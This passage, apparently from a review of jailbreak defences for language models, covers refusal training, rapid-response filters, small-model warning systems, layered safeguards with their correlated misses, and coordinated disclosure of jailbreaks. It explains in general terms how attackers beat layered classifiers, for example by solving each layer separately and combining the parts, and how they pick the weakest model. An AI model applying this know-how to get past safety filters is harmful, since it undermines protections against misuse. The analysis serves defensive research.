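Later methods try to protect refusal in more places. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) remove the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens, and often make the model start from 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. This combines Yu and colleagues' approach with Qi and colleagues' proposed remedy for shallow refusals. The combination reduced attack success by about 95% across four model families and six attacks. Xie and colleagues compute the direction once, before training, because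 they found that a constantly updated direction was unstable and often stopped controlling refusal.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* argues that such methods still strengthen a single refusal mechanism. Its training method finds one refusal direction, removes it, and trains the model until it refuses again. It then finds the next direction, removes both, and repeats. Six jailbreaks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average against the trained models, which still answered 88.5% of harmless requests, but the method worked far less well against forced openings, especially on Llama 3 8B. Varying the first words of refusals, as Labunets suggests, would be a simpler way to spread the signal out, though the evidence comes from one small model.

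A fix can also work better on some models than on others. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a model to keep its activations the same whether or not a jailbreak surrounds a request. Against fixed jailbreak templates, this cut attack success from 62.6% to 0% on Qwen3-8B, from 63.2% to 2.4% on Qwen3-1.7B and from 73.5% to 11.2% on a small Gemma 4 model. A related method, which trains the model to keep its answers the same, reduced attack success to 0% on GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-reasoning but left it at 51.0% on Qwen3-1.7B. A developer who borrows a defence that worked on one model therefore still has to test it on the new one.

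### Blocking a whole family after one example

Developers don't need to know how a jailbreak works inside the model to block others like it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) tested how quickly a developer could react to six new jailbreak techniques, including ciphers, prompts filled with examples of harmful answers, and conversations that escalate over several turns. For each technique, a language model read a successful example and tried to write 1,000 similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. The researchers then trained a filter to tell these from ordinary requests.

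With one real example of each technique, the filter cut attack success by an average of 99.6% on new jailbreaks of the same kind, and by 93.6% on variants it had not seen. The variants of the cipher attack, for example, used Morse code, while the original examples used other codes. A technique that had worked half the time before would then work about 0.2% of the time in its original form and 3.2% of the time as a variant.

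Training the filter on all the generated examples reduced the average success rate of familiar jailbreaks and variants from 12% to about 1.3%. A different defence, which searched prompts for characteristic patterns of text, also worked well on familiar jailbreaks but much less well on variants. The trained filter had therefore learned something broader than the wording of the examples.

Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly, but this result looks a little better than it should because the researchers took the ordinary requests for training and testing from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. A filter might block harmless requests about chemistry or computer security more often, because their wording is closer to that of real attacks.

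The variants also belonged to the six families already in the training data, so the experiment doesn't test whether the defence works against a new family. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* attempts this harder generalisation by breaking published attacks into skills and training the model on many combinations of those skills instead of on complete attacks. It reports better resistance to attacks left out of training, including some that take several turns, without many extra refusals. It also finds that covering more skills helps more than adding examples of the same ones. This is what we would expect if new attacks mostly recombine old skills, but this training offers no obvious protection against an attack that uses a really new skill.

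Rapid response also depends on someone noticing the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume the developer can identify successful jailbreaks afterwards, but warn that this may be too late if a single answer can cause serious harm. The approach suits misuse that takes many exchanges, because the developer has time to intervene. They also acknowledge that attackers who know about the method might design jailbreaks around it. A fresh search got past the retrained models in the "purple" experiment, and the UK AI Security Institute expected that one would also get past OpenAI's fixes to GPT-5.6.

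### Small models that give warning

The transfer of jailbreaks between models usually helps attackers, but Cai and colleagues use it for defence. Before a request reaches the large model, a very small model drafts 20 answers. A filter reads the request with each draft, and the system blocks the request if the filter flags more than 15% of the drafts (at least four).

The jailbreak doesn't have to work reliably on the small model. Suppose the filter flags 30% of drafts for a jailbreak prompt and 2% for a harmless one. If the drafts were independent, the chance of at least four flags in 20 drafts would be about 89% for the jailbreak and less than 0.1% for the harmless prompt. Real drafts for the same prompt resemble one another, so the real gap would be smaller.

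The benefit depended heavily on the attack. The system missed 57% fewer GCG jailbreaks than the same filter reading only the prompt, but only 7.7% fewer AutoDAN jailbreaks. It also missed 17.4% fewer jailbreaks on average than a filter that read the large model's real answer. However, the standard deviation of that improvement was 44.65 percentage points, so the system must have done worse in at least one setting.

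The time saving was clearer. Catching a jailbreak took between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds, while waiting for the large model's full answer took more than five minutes in the slowest case. The system judged 98% of harmless requests correctly, about the same as the other filters, and added only 0.59% to their response time.

Those harmless requests were general writing and reasoning tasks, so the results on them are weak evidence of how the system would treat a nurse asking about overdoses. The small model also weakens the defence when the attacker uses a cipher that only the large model can decode. A model that can't read a request will write nonsense, which contains nothing for a filter to flag. Cai and colleagues think that differences in vocabulary make it hard to design a prompt that fools both models, but an attacker may only need one that the small model doesn't understand.

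### Testing each new model

If failures are partly accidents of training, a developer can't rely on tests of an earlier model. The most effective attack template usually differed between Chang and colleagues' pretraining runs, so testers who use an old ranking of attacks may try the wrong ones.

An average attack success rate can also be misleading. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on ten models under the same conditions. GPT-5.1 had an average attack success rate of 29.5%, but six attacks never worked and one worked 94% of the time. On GPT-OSS-120B, the average was 9.1% and half of the attacks never worked. But one attack succeeded 82% of the time and another 51.1%, and those two account for almost half of the total. An attacker will use the attack that works, so the average greatly understates the danger.

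Users also cannot assume that a newer model is safer. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, two families of attack succeeded in 2.72% of attempts on Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% on the newer Fable 5.1. The success rate of simple persuasion, which was not adapted to the model's answers, rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. Someone who had tested only Fable 5 would probably have dismissed simple persuasion, but it was nearly as effective on Fable 5.1 as an elaborate search.

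Developers can still begin testing each release with attacks that worked before, then use the rest of their testing budget to look for new ones. Jailbreaks that were strong on one of the models Chang and colleagues tested were usually strong on the others, and Helm and colleagues could identify the most vulnerable models with only 50 prompts.

That search can't be exhaustive. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes a public collection of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics. Choosing one request and two different tactics, and counting the order of the tactics, gives

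50,500 × 13,311 × 13,310 ≈ 8.9 trillion

combinations. The article reports on a system that chooses combinations similar to those that have already worked on the target, instead of drawing them at random. This suits weaknesses that vary between models, because the search adapts to each one. But a search that concentrates on past successes can neglect techniques it hasn't tried, so testers would still need some random draws.

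### How much a second layer helps

Safeguards with different weaknesses can cover for one another. Suppose one safeguard misses a share p₁ of attacks and another misses p₂. The share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are independent, ρ is 0 and only the product remains. With two layers that each miss 5%, the product is 0.25%. At a correlation of 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.0475, or 2.375%, for a total of about 2.6%.

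The same formula applies to mistakes on harmless requests. The last column below is based on the assumptions that each layer wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, that the system blocks a request if either layer flags it, and that these mistakes are as correlated as the misses.

| Correlation | Attacks that pass both layers | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
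| 0.5 | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 1% |

Independent layers stop the most attacks but also block the most harmless requests, because each layer makes different mistakes. Developers can reduce this trade-off by combining the layers' scores instead of letting any one layer block a request alone. Cunningham and colleagues combine a probe and a filter this way, using a small fraction of the compute their earlier design needed.

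It isn't clear how much correlation to expect between safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured values from almost 0 to about 0.65, with the high values between safeguards that mostly blocked little. Timm and colleagues recommend independent filters for inputs and outputs, plus monitoring of the model's reasoning and activations. Layers that read different things should share fewer misses than two copies of the same filter. Building the filter from a separate pretraining run might also help, but probably not much by itself, since Chang and colleagues found that models from separate runs shared most of their weaknesses.

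These figures describe a fixed collection of attacks, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.25% chance of passing both layers, 1,000 attempts will produce at least one success about 92% of the time. At 2.6% per attempt, 100 attempts give a 93% chance of at least one success.

An attacker who can tell which layer blocked a prompt can succeed in even fewer attempts. Finding a prompt that passes both independent layers takes 400 attempts on average, compared with 20 for a single layer. If the attacker can solve each layer separately and then join the two solutions in one prompt, the total is about 40. The two parts may interfere with each other, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* attack worked roughly this way, combining one part aimed at the classifier with a separate jailbreak for the model's own refusals.

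Developers can make this harder by showing the same message whichever layer blocks a request, and by suspending accounts that trigger the filters repeatedly. Honest users would then find it harder to learn why the system blocked their requests, and biologists or security researchers might lose their accounts because their legitimate work triggers the filters.

### Telling other companies about a shared flaw

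When one jailbreak works on several companies' models, fixing one product leaves the others exposed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers often have no good way to warn the other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks involving threats such as chemical and biological weapons, but require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Those agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to tell a second company about a jailbreak that also works on its model. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

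Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other companies whose models are affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar arrangements for other dangers, and eventually an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak by a common standard, notify every affected company at once, and let the researcher publish after a limited time for repairs. They base this proposal on ordinary software security, where a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute has done this since 1988. FLARE-AI, a tool released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI systems to that centre.

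Google has replied that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool, since fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Peng and colleagues' results support this claim for filters, because a company that receives one example could protect its product quickly. The results don't show that the company could repair the weakness in the model itself, so Google may be right about that kind of fix.

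A clearinghouse would also collect working jailbreaks for many products in one place, so a leak or theft would do more damage. It would help less with jailbreaks that exploit one model's peculiarities, and its staff would have to test each report on other models before deciding whom to notify. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in more outside testing, but the gaps in reporting are still real.

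### Attackers can choose the weakest model

An attacker who fails on one model can also move to another. In FAR.AI's test, a random search for a universal jailbreak cost an average of $58 on Grok 4.5, $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than $14,000 on each of the other two models, if they had a universal jailbreak at all. An attacker who can use any of the four needs to spend only $58 on average. Doubling the security of the two most secure models wouldn't change that figure, but fixing Grok alone would raise it to $278. If the least secure model is also less capable, it is less useful to the attacker, so strong safeguards on the most capable models still matter.

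Timm and colleagues therefore propose, as a minimum standard for all companies, that no known or easily discovered combination of their 67 techniques should reliably get a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. They argue that companies could meet this standard with defences that competitors already use and have described publicly.

A fixed standard encourages companies to train their models to pass that particular test. Grok 4.5 resisted a template that had worked on earlier Grok models but remained vulnerable to hundreds of other combinations, so resisting one set of prompts can be weak evidence that a model is secure. Timm and colleagues plan to update their standard, and acknowledge that meeting it wouldn't make a model secure, partly because it leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's answers.

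The standard also can't do much about models that anyone can download. Their users can leave out the filters and, as Arditi and colleagues showed, remove most refusals by editing the parameters. Better safeguards on commercial models therefore prevent misuse only where those models can give help that the open ones can't.
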